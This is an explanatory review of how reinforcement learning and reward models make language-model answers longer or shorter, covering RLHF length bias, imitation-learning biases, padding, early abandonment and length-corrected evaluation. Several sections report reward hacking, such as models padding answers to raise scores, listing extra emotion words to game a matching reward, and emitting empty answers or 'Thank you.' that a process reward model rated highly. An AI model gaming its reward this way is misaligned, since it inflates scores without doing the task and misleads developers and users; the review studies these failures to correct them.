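# Does reward make language models' answers longer or shorter? Evidence from RLHF and reasoning training

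## How can a reward change the length of an answer?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since 2022, AI developers have used it at scale in the later stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually to make answers more helpful or more often correct. The training also makes answers longer or shorter, sometimes on purpose and sometimes as a side effect.

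### How a model writes and how training changes it

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and what it has written so far, and draws one. The vocabulary includes an end token that closes the answer, so stopping has its own probability at every step. The model writes until it draws the end token or reaches an externally set maximum length. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that this is unusual, because in classical reinforcement learning the environment typically determines when an episode ends, while here the model's own behaviour determines the length.

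A small change in the probability of stopping at each step can greatly change the length of an answer. If the end token had a constant 1 in 500 chance at each step, answers would average 500 tokens, and fewer than 2% would reach 2,000. If that chance fell to 1 in 1,000, the average would double and about 14% would reach 2,000. Real probabilities vary with the text, but *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) proves a more general result: as long as the end token keeps some minimum probability at every step, answers become exponentially rarer as they get longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), a study of how AI providers could inflate the number of tokens in an answer, found a sharply lower average probability of stopping in the inflated answers.

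In reinforcement learning, a language model is a policy, a rule for choosing the next token, and a rollout is one complete answer sampled from it. Each rollout receives a score, called the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score new answers. In mathematics and programming, the score can be a verifiable reward, which comes from a simple check of whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. Models trained on verifiable rewards often write a reasoning trace, the working that comes before the final answer.

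What actually moves the model is the advantage, or how much better or worse a rollout scored than expected. Say the model answers one prompt four times and gets two right, for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. Training then nudges every token choice in a rollout, up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative. In its simplest form the update follows

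$$\sum_t A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $A$ is the advantage, $x$ the prompt, $y_t$ the token at step $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. The end token is one of the $y_t$. If the two correct rollouts happened to stop after 300 tokens and the wrong ones after 900, the model gets a push toward stopping early, although nobody asked for shorter answers.

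### Paying or charging for every step

Classical reinforcement learning developed around games and robots, where the agent often receives some reward at every step of an episode. An old rule of thumb for that setting is that a positive reward per step favours staying in the episode, while a negative one favours ending it.

Suppose an agent can reach a goal at step 20 of an episode that lasts at most 100 steps. If it gets +1 per step and +10 for the goal, reaching the goal at step 20 earns 20 + 10 = 30, while walking in circles until step 100 earns 100, so an agent that maximises its reward never finishes. If it gets −1 per step instead, reaching the goal earns −20 + 10 = −10. If there is also a cliff three steps away, jumping off it ends the episode with −3, which is a higher reward than reaching the goal.

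The size of the rewards matters as well as their sign. With +1 per step, finishing would give the higher total if the goal were worth more than 80. With a penalty of 1 per step, reaching the goal would beat going over the cliff if the goal were worth more than 17. Without a cliff, the same penalty has the effect its designer probably wanted, because reaching the goal at step 15 gives a total of −5, which is better than reaching it at step 20. Whether a per-step penalty leads the agent to reach the goal sooner or to go over a cliff therefore depends on which ways of ending the episode are available.

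In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied agents that learn from reward given by a person watching them. People tend to give more positive than negative reward, and agents that valued future reward highly went round in loops, which Knox and Stone call positive circuits, instead of reaching the goal. Most earlier projects had avoided this problem, apparently without noticing it, by making their agents give little weight to future reward. Knox and Stone instead let the task continue after the goal, so that reaching it no longer cut off future reward.

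The cliff has a counterpart in a game that went viral in China, described in ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*. A wolf earned +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for each second. After 20,000 rounds of training, it had learned to run into the rock. That was the best strategy only for a bad hunter, since the reward for a catch outweighs the time penalty for even a very long chase. Suppose a chase takes 30 seconds and so loses 3 points, while a quick crash loses 1.1. Chasing then scores better on average only if the wolf succeeds at least about one time in five. With more training, the wolf did learn to catch sheep. A time penalty can therefore teach an unskilled agent to quit before it has learned that persisting can earn more.

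### Survival and termination bias

Researchers in imitation learning came across both effects by accident. In this setting, the agent gets no reward from its environment and has only recordings of an expert. In the adversarial version, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's moves from the expert's and outputs $D$, the estimated probability that a move came from the expert. Researchers commonly converted $D$ into a reward using either $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, or $\log D$, which is never positive. Both rise as the agent's moves look more expert. But the agent implicitly receives zero reward after an episode ends, so $-\log(1-D)$ gives it a reason to prolong the episode, while $\log D$ gives it a reason to end the episode early.

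Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) give an example of this with three states in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With the positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the move to state 2, about 0.48 for the move to the goal, and roughly zero for moving back from state 2 to state 1, which the expert never does. If each reward shrinks by 1% per step of delay, the expert's path has a total reward of about 0.77. An agent that goes to state 2, moves back to state 1 once, and then follows the expert's path gets about 1.06.

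Kostrikov and colleagues also tested Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep hopping without falling. They gave the agent no demonstrations and held an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did. It still reached about a third of the expert's score. On simulated robot-arm tasks that call for finishing quickly, the same positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. They solved this by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that ending no longer gives zero reward by default.

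Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two effects survival bias and termination bias. They tested agents in small grid worlds, some of which have wrong ways to end an episode. With the positive formula, episodes ran to the time limit in all five tasks, and the success rate was 3% in one and zero in the rest. One task has four doors: opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts. Under a constant negative reward, with no demonstrations, the agent headed for the nearest door, which was the red one about a quarter of the time. (Their final evaluation has it at 38%.)

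They propose a "neutral" reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. It had the best or joint-best success rate on all five tasks. On the four-door task, the learned negative reward produced shorter episodes and fewer successes than the neutral one (93% against 97%). With 60 test runs per method, that is a difference of two or three runs, which is weak evidence. The gap was wider (85% against 97%) in a room where touching lava also ends the episode.

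*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) reports nearly the reverse ranking. It tested eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. The positive formula worked on all six, the negative one worked on two, and the neutral one scored close to zero on three. Wang and Li suspect that survival bias is rarer than people thought. I think the choice of tasks explains much of this result.

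In four of the six tasks (Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and BipedalWalker), the episode ends when the robot falls, so success depends mostly on staying in the episode and a bias toward survival helps. The negative formula succeeded on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where the agent can't end the episode early.

When episodes can vary in length, then, the sign of the reward may explain much of the performance that researchers credit to learning. The maintainers of imitation, an open-source library of these methods, note that an algorithm can solve some standard test tasks by learning only the reward's sign. By default, their code stops with an error if someone tries to train such methods on episodes of variable length. However, fixing the length significantly hurt performance on a set of arcade games in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), which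 used fixed 1,000-step episodes for robot tasks but not for those games.

### Why the rule doesn't carry over directly

This reasoning does not carry over directly to language models, even if each token is treated as a step, because a model usually gets its reward once, when the answer is complete, and zero before that. If a reward $R$ arrives at step $T$, its value at the first step is $\gamma^{T-1}R$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the reward shrinks with each step of delay. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma$ to 1, so the value is $R$ whatever the answer's length. If $\gamma$ were 0.999 and a correct answer earned a reward of 1, that value would be 0.91 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.37 for one of 1,000. Discounting would therefore favour short answers, but few researchers have tried it.

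The sign of a single final reward doesn't matter when each answer's advantage is measured against the average score. Adding 5 to every answer's score also raises the average by 5, so the advantages stay the same. Adding 5 per token instead would favor longer answers, because their scores would rise by more than the average.

Training must therefore affect length in some other way. Extra tokens may change the score, either because more working leads to more correct answers or because a reward model scores long answers higher. Developers may explicitly penalize tokens. The training formula may also weight long and short rollouts differently, for example by dividing an answer's loss by its length, even when the reward doesn't depend on length. In each case the starting model matters too, since training can only reinforce rollouts that the model already sometimes produces.

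The classical rule still applies when the reward is a sum over tokens. In an early version of *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), a method for training a model from demonstrations alone, almost every token received a reward of zero or more, and the end token's reward did not stand out. Answers grew out of control. Giving one score for the whole answer, at the end token, stopped the growth.

A reward that looks like a single number can also be a sum of negative terms. The log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is above zero, so an extra token can never raise the total. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports that training on a likelihood-based reward was unstable when answers could vary in length and stable when they all had the same length. This fits the classical rule, and the maintainers of the imitation library also recommend fixed length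 as a remedy.

Rewarding each reasoning step affects length less predictably. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. When they summed the scores, training collapsed by about the 25th update. The model wrote the preliminary thinking, which scored well, and left out the steps that solve the problem. Another way of computing the advantage favored answers with fewer steps, and the model responded by writing one step with a very large number of tokens. When Cheng and colleagues instead valued each answer by its worst step, training stayed stable for much longer. Eventually, though, the model produced empty answers or just "Thank you.", which the process reward model scored highly because it could not detect that nothing would follow. Adding a correctness check on a tenth of the problems considerably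 reduced this failure.

### Padding, brevity, abandonment and truncation

Suppose a model is asked to find and fix a bug in a program. Padding is text that makes the answer no more correct or useful, such as three paragraphs restating the fix. Brevity is a shorter answer that still does the job, such as the corrected line and a sentence explaining the change. Abandonment is when the model stops before the task is done although budget remains. For example, it opens two of nine files, writes that the cause is unclear, and ends its answer. Truncation is when an outside limit cuts the answer off, for example when the model is halfway through writing the fix.

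A model can learn to pad its answers even when the reward doesn't directly favor length. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names emotions in its own words and is scored by matching those words against a reference list. Synonyms did not affect the score, and each additional word gave the model another chance of a match, so it produced long strings of emotion words.

Truncated answers are easy to count. Cheng and colleagues track the clip ratio, which is the share of answers that reach the maximum length, set at 8,192 tokens in their experiments. Truncation can distort training, because an answer cut off before its conclusion will normally fail a correctness check even if its reasoning was good.

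A lower token count doesn't show whether a model has become more concise or has started giving up early, because the model generates the end token itself in both cases. For example, a model that uses 1,000 tokens on each of 100 problems might average about 700 after training. It may have shortened every answer by 30%, or it may write 70 answers as before and give up on the other 30 almost at once. If the model always got those 30 wrong, its accuracy stays the same and doesn't reveal the difference. Making the model continue on those 30 would show whether it could have solved some of them with its remaining tokens, and so whether giving up lost any correct answers.

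## Why did training on human preferences make answers longer?

People who compare answers for RLHF pick the longer one slightly more often than the shorter one. The scores of a reward model trained on their choices can depend on length much more strongly than the choices did, and the policy then writes longer answers because they score higher. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured each of these steps in *A Long Way to Go*.

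### A slight lean in the data

Singhal and colleagues used three public datasets of paired answers. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions from StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD is synthetic. A language model writes both answers, and the one written under an instruction such as "be unhelpful" counts as worse. Always choosing the longer answer would match the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD.

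*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that people had a consistent but modest preference for longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that people find complex answers hard to assess and take length as a sign of thoroughness.

Developers often use a language model in place of human raters to label training data and evaluate the results, and most of these judges favour longer answers more strongly than people do. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did. The average across judges was 4.7 points, though two small models favoured longer answers slightly less than people did. When people rated two answers as equally good but the judge chose one, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

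*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long-form answers, shows a weaker version of the same pattern. In 248 of the 419 comparisons where GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the long answer over a concise one that people preferred. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that on medical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. That comparison holds the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer constant, but not the quality of the answer, so some of the difference may be because longer answers were better.

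### From a slight lean to a strong correlation

Developers train a reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores, $R$, predicts which answer people chose:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}.$$

A reward model that could use only length would fit the WebGPT data best by scoring the longer answer about 0.23 higher, which corresponds to a 55.7% chance that the longer answer wins. That is only a slight preference between two answers in the data, but a policy can gain the extra 0.23 on every prompt by writing more.

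The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained favored longer answers much more strongly. Across eight sampled answers to each prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Yet on WebGPT the reward model predicted the human choice only 61.5% of the time, less than six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

To find out why reward models favor longer answers, researchers trained them for several passes over the preference data and tracked the gap between the two answers' scores in each pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most of the data. In most of the pairs with large gaps, people had preferred the longer answer. When a model gave a much higher score to the answer people had rejected, that answer was nearly always the longer one. Length is easy to learn, and when better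 patterns are hard to learn, a small set of easy pairs can largely determine how a model scores answers.

One remedy is to balance the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at every difference in length. On Stack this worked fairly well: the correlation between reward and length vanished, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, clearly above chance. On WebGPT the correlation also vanished, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, so without length the reward model had learned almost nothing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 despite the balancing. Increasing the reward model from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved its accuracy only marginally.

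### What the policy learned to write

Singhal and colleagues then trained policies against these reward models. They started from versions of Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, that had already learned to imitate example answers. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual choice for RLHF at the time, which here maximised

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}).$$

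The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Answers grew longer on all three datasets.

To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Suppose 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1, both before and after training. A model that switches from 100-token to 200-token answers gains a full point of reward, even though answers of the same length score no better than before. The gain within each bin is zero, so length explains the whole increase in reward.

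| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because few answers before training were as long as those after it, so there was little to compare within each bin. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with $\lambda$ three times as large, which kept the lengths before and after training closer together. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so length still explained most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

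Stack looks better partly because its answers had little room to grow. The evaluation cut answers off at 256 tokens, so an average of 257 means nearly all of them reached the limit. Without it, answers on Stack may have grown more.

The last row of the table comes from a cruder experiment. Singhal and colleagues threw out the learned reward model and paid the policy only for coming close to a target length $L$:

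$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD, in each case more than the starting model wrote. This reward doesn't measure whether an answer is right or even on topic, yet policies trained on it beat the starting model about as often as ordinary RLHF did. The win rates differed by one or two points, which is within sampling error for 500 test prompts per dataset.

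The judges here, OpenAI models used in place of people, did not simply favor longer answers. On WebGPT, the policy with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as ordinary RLHF. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave 141 tokens, but those answers won only 48% of the time. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model also gave longer answers (167 tokens) and a lower win rate (53%). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty ruled out repetitive text, so the policy could reach the target length only by writing more descriptively. If so, rewarding length can improve answers a little by drawing out detail that the model could already supply.

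### Attempts to hold length down

They also tried to stop answers from getting longer, first by changing PPO and then by changing the reward model's training data. The table gives the average answer length in tokens after training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Larger charge for drift | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Rescaling rewards by recent batches | 128 | 249 | 82 |
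| Leaving out long rollouts | 127 | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 |
| Balanced preference data | no result | 148 | 82 |
| Extra pairs with off-topic answers | 139 | 256 | 112 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 | 244 | 97 |

The length penalty added to the reward for answers shorter than the starting average and subtracted from it for longer ones. On two of the datasets, training with this penalty failed, meaning that the reward did not rise. Stricter versions generally made this worse. Every change to PPO that did work still produced longer answers than the starting model and reached a lower reward than ordinary PPO.

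The exception was training on balanced comparisons from Stack, where answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred them to the 257-token answers of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. So preference training can make answers both shorter and better if the reward model has something other than length to learn from. On RLCD, where balancing had left the correlation almost intact, answers still grew and lost to those from ordinary PPO.

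Two further experiments suggest that the preferences led to the longer answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets. On WebGPT, they grew from 100 to 164 tokens. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons labeled by which answer was less harmful. Its scores tended to fall as answers got longer (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO against it did not lengthen answers. A short refusal is usually harmless, so longer answers had no advantage under this reward.

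### The same growth in 2026

Reward models have improved since 2023, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some now even score concise wrong answers above correct ones. But answers can still grow longer with a recent reward model. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, using the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off Qwen's reasoning mode and took the prompts from a public collection of chatbot comparisons.

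The training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, answers grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The score from the benchmark's standard pairwise judge, without correction for length, rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

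Their correction, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, divides the reward by a factor that grows with length:

$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the answer and $\bar\ell$ the average for its group. Subtracting a charge for tokens would let a policy gain by being brief even when its answers are bad. Division takes little from a reward that is already near zero, so a bad answer gains almost nothing by being short. With this correction, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8. Under ordinary GRPO, length climbed throughout training, whereas with the correction it rose at first and then fell back.

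The correction was also tiny. In these experiments $\alpha$ was 0.00133, so an answer of average length lost about 0.13% of its reward and one twice as long lost about 0.27%. GRPO divides by the spread of scores, so even a difference that small can matter when the answers to a prompt otherwise score alike. Still, such a small correction prevented the doubling, which suggests that the extra tokens had added very little reward.

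Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) changed the reward in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward model compares answers along three learned dimensions, which they describe as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The method computes an advantage for each dimension and rescales the three to the same spread before adding them, so a dimension that tracks length cannot dominate just because its numbers are larger. A monitor also lowers the weight of any dimension that starts to dominate during training.

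When applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this approach produced answers with an average length of 1,600, compared with 1,893 for GRPO with an ordinary single-score reward model. Its length-corrected win rate, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, was 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for GRPO. Umer and colleagues call the lengths tokens, but they are probably characters. Their figure for Qwen3-8B before training is 3,100, about four times the 778 tokens that Li and colleagues counted on the same benchmark, and English averages about four characters per token.

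Umer and colleagues give no starting length for the Llama model, so these figures rank the methods by answer length but don't show which ones lengthened answers. The figures do show that the reward model alone doesn't determine length. An older method, General Preference Optimization, used a reward model of the same kind and size and produced answers averaging 3,249. When Umer and colleagues kept the three dimensions but rescaled them together instead of separately, length rose from 1,600 to 2,104. Their method shortened answers from Qwen3-8B, which was wordy to begin with, from 3,100 to 2,186, while its win rate improved.

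### Padding or information?

Longer answers may simply be better. Singhal and colleagues give an example in which the model has to say what a strong magnet could separate. Before training, it chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added seven more sentences. Some of these explain why the other options fail, which a student might find useful. Another wrongly attributes the separation to a magnetic force between the two metals. Counting tokens can't distinguish the useful sentences from the wrong one.

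Human preferences carry information about quality. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Their choices recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.91, while scoring the same documents against a detailed checklist gave 0.15. But the preferred answer can be worse in the ways that matter most. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria.

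Length-controlled evaluation is meant to remove the effect of length from comparisons between models' answers. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the benchmark was easy to game. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

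Their remedy is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{model} + \phi \tanh(\Delta\ell/s) + \text{instruction}\big).$$

The first term measures how good the model is overall, and the last measures how its performance varies with the difficulty of the instruction. In the middle term, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The tanh flattens, so each further increase in length has less effect. Setting the middle term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

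After this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when the prompt asked for brevity or detail. The correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF fell the most in the rankings, as expected if their developers had been benefiting from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

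The length correction can remove too much or too little. It treats everything that length contributes as bias, so it also removes credit for information that required a longer answer. But it doesn't always remove the whole effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths. A higher score after the correction is therefore decent evidence that answers improved, but a drop doesn't prove they were padded.

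Li and colleagues' results for their smaller model, Qwen3-4B, depended heavily on the measure used. Under ordinary GRPO, its uncorrected Arena-Hard score rose from 66.6 to 85.8, but its length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as its AlpacaEval answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. With the rescaled reward, its Arena-Hard score was 85.9 and its AlpacaEval score rose to 44.1.

These runs also give a rough estimate of the padding. On Arena-Hard, ordinary GRPO added 1,235 tokens to Qwen3-4B's answers, and the corrected version reached the same score with 997 fewer, so about four-fifths of the added length did not raise the judge's score. For Qwen3-8B, practically none of it did. Arena-Hard does not correct for length, so if the judge favours long answers, these estimates understate the padding.

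The estimate compares two separately trained models. It shows that equally good answers were available at about half the length, but not that someone could delete half of each long answer without loss. A model also judged the answers' quality, and a reader who needed one of the omitted details might disagree with its judgment.

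## Do newer reward models still favour longer answers?

Most newer reward models still favour longer answers on chat questions, though far more weakly than the reward models of 2023 did. On school mathematics, several newer ones score a long correct answer lower than a short one. Wang and colleagues still describe exploiting length and style as the most common form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. But a policy can exploit length by writing either longer or shorter answers, so researchers have to measure which of the two each reward model favours.

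### A test with padded maths answers

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Four are recent models near the top of a standard leaderboard, three from Skywork's V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa network.

For each problem, the researchers sampled 100 solutions from a small Llama model and picked one correct and one incorrect. They had the same model rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length without changing the answer. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the rewritten ones 477. A reward model that ignored length would score the original and rewritten versions above the incorrect solution equally often.

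| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

When the two answers were about equally long, DeBERTa did no better than chance. Its 83.7% therefore reflects a preference for the longer answer rather than skill at maths. AllenAI-Llama-8B usually scored the right answer higher when it was short, but about 300 extra words raised the model's error rate from 19% to 44%.

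Some of that drop may have causes other than length. The small Llama model could have introduced mistakes while padding, and an artificial rewrite may read badly for other reasons.

### How curation can overcorrect

The developers of the newer models curated their training comparisons to remove the preference for verbose answers. *One Bias After Another* suggests that they overcorrected and created a bias towards shorter answers.

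As an invented example of one way this could happen, suppose that 100 extra words in a chat answer usually add detail worth 0.3 points, and that developers choose training comparisons in which the longer answer wins only half the time. A reward model can fit those data by adding 0.3 points for the detail and subtracting 0.3 for the words. The two cancel out in chat. A maths solution padded with 300 extra words contains no new detail, so it loses 0.9 points, which may be enough for a wrong answer to beat it.

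All four newer models show the same preference on padded maths, which fits this explanation. But they also differ from DeBERTa in age and design, and the three Skywork models aren't independent cases because they share a training pipeline. Training one network on the same comparisons before and after curation would be a cleaner test.

### Chat, maths and pooled data

Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that gave lower scores to padded maths answers, can favour longer answers on chat prompts. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a set of difficult prompts in fields such as medicine, history and engineering, with no dedicated maths or programming data. GPT-4o wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model, by default Skywork-Llama-8B, picked the best and the worst.

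Across 5,000 prompts with five answers each, length and score had a correlation of 0.31. The best-scoring answers were 7.5% longer than the worst-scoring ones (5,343 characters against 4,969). The longest of the five answers scored highest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Yin and colleagues conclude that length was not the dominant factor, which seems right. But a mild preference can still matter in training, and Qwen3-8B's chat answers doubled in length when it was trained with this reward model.

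The correlation of 0.31 also overstates how much a policy can gain from writing longer answers, because it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 120 words that score 1.0 and 0.9, and another has answers of 400 and 420 words that score 3.0 and 2.9. Longer answers score much higher when the four are pooled, but the longer answer to each prompt scores lower. A policy can't choose its prompts, and GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is the relevant one.

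*One Bias After Another* reports both within-prompt and pooled correlations between length and score, shown in the table. For the within-prompt correlations, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each prompt from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The pooled figures are rank correlations from a different benchmark, so only signs and rough sizes are comparable across columns.

| Reward model | Pooled, mixed tasks | Within prompt, chat | Within prompt, maths |
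|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

The correlation between answer length and reward depends on whether answers are pooled across prompts or compared within each prompt. For the same chat answers, its average size across the five reward models was 0.316 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the sign also changed, from clearly positive in the pooled data to slightly negative within chat prompts.

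Among ordinary maths answers, the four newer models' scores hardly vary with length (last column), which is surprising after the padding test. Their penalty in that test may apply only to answers far longer than usual, or it may be a response to the style of the rewrites. Either way, a policy that starts out writing ordinary solutions would face little pressure on length at first, whereas the padding test alone would have suggested strong pressure toward shorter answers.

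### Removing length from a trained reward model

Developers can correct a reward model without retraining it. Before it outputs a score, a reward model condenses the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, $h$. In *One Bias After Another*, the researchers averaged these lists over padded solutions and over concise ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that tracks verbosity. They then removed that component and computed the score as usual:

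$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because it had relied almost entirely on length. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The researchers fitted a new direction for chat, which cut the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. They had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers, and used a length-controlled judge to compare its picks before and after the correction. The corrected picks won more than half the time for four of the five reward models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B they won 46% of the time, so bringing the correlation closer to zero made its choices worse.

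An earlier method, published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, fits a smooth curve of score against length over a whole set of answers and subtracts it. On chat, it reduced the average pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. However, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the method removed a trend between prompts but introduced new ones within them. On chat, the within-prompt correlations became negative for all four newer models, reaching −0.228 for the smallest. On maths, all four became positive, and the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

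*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as separate biases. An answer with more paragraphs is usually longer, so a reward model that no longer favours length may still favour the formatting of long answers.

### Reversing the direction during training

These correlations don't show what a policy would learn from the scores. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing how a learned score depended on length and then training a policy on that score.

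PPO usually trains a critic, a second network that estimates the chance that an answer will turn out correct. Li and colleagues trained one on maths problems together with a policy based on Qwen3-4B, then froze it and used its estimate as the reward. Shorter reasoning scored higher. This was partly justified, because accuracy fell from 92% in the shortest tenth of answers to 14% at the token limit. But the score also fell with length among answers to the same problem with the same outcome (a correlation of −0.43), where shorter answers were no more correct.

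The correction subtracts an offset that depends on length:

$$\hat R = v - b(\ell),$$

where $v$ is the critic's estimate for the whole answer, $\ell$ is its length and $b(\ell)$ is the average deviation in score at that length. They calculated the deviations separately for correct and incorrect answers and averaged the two, so that the correction would not erase the real difference between right and wrong.

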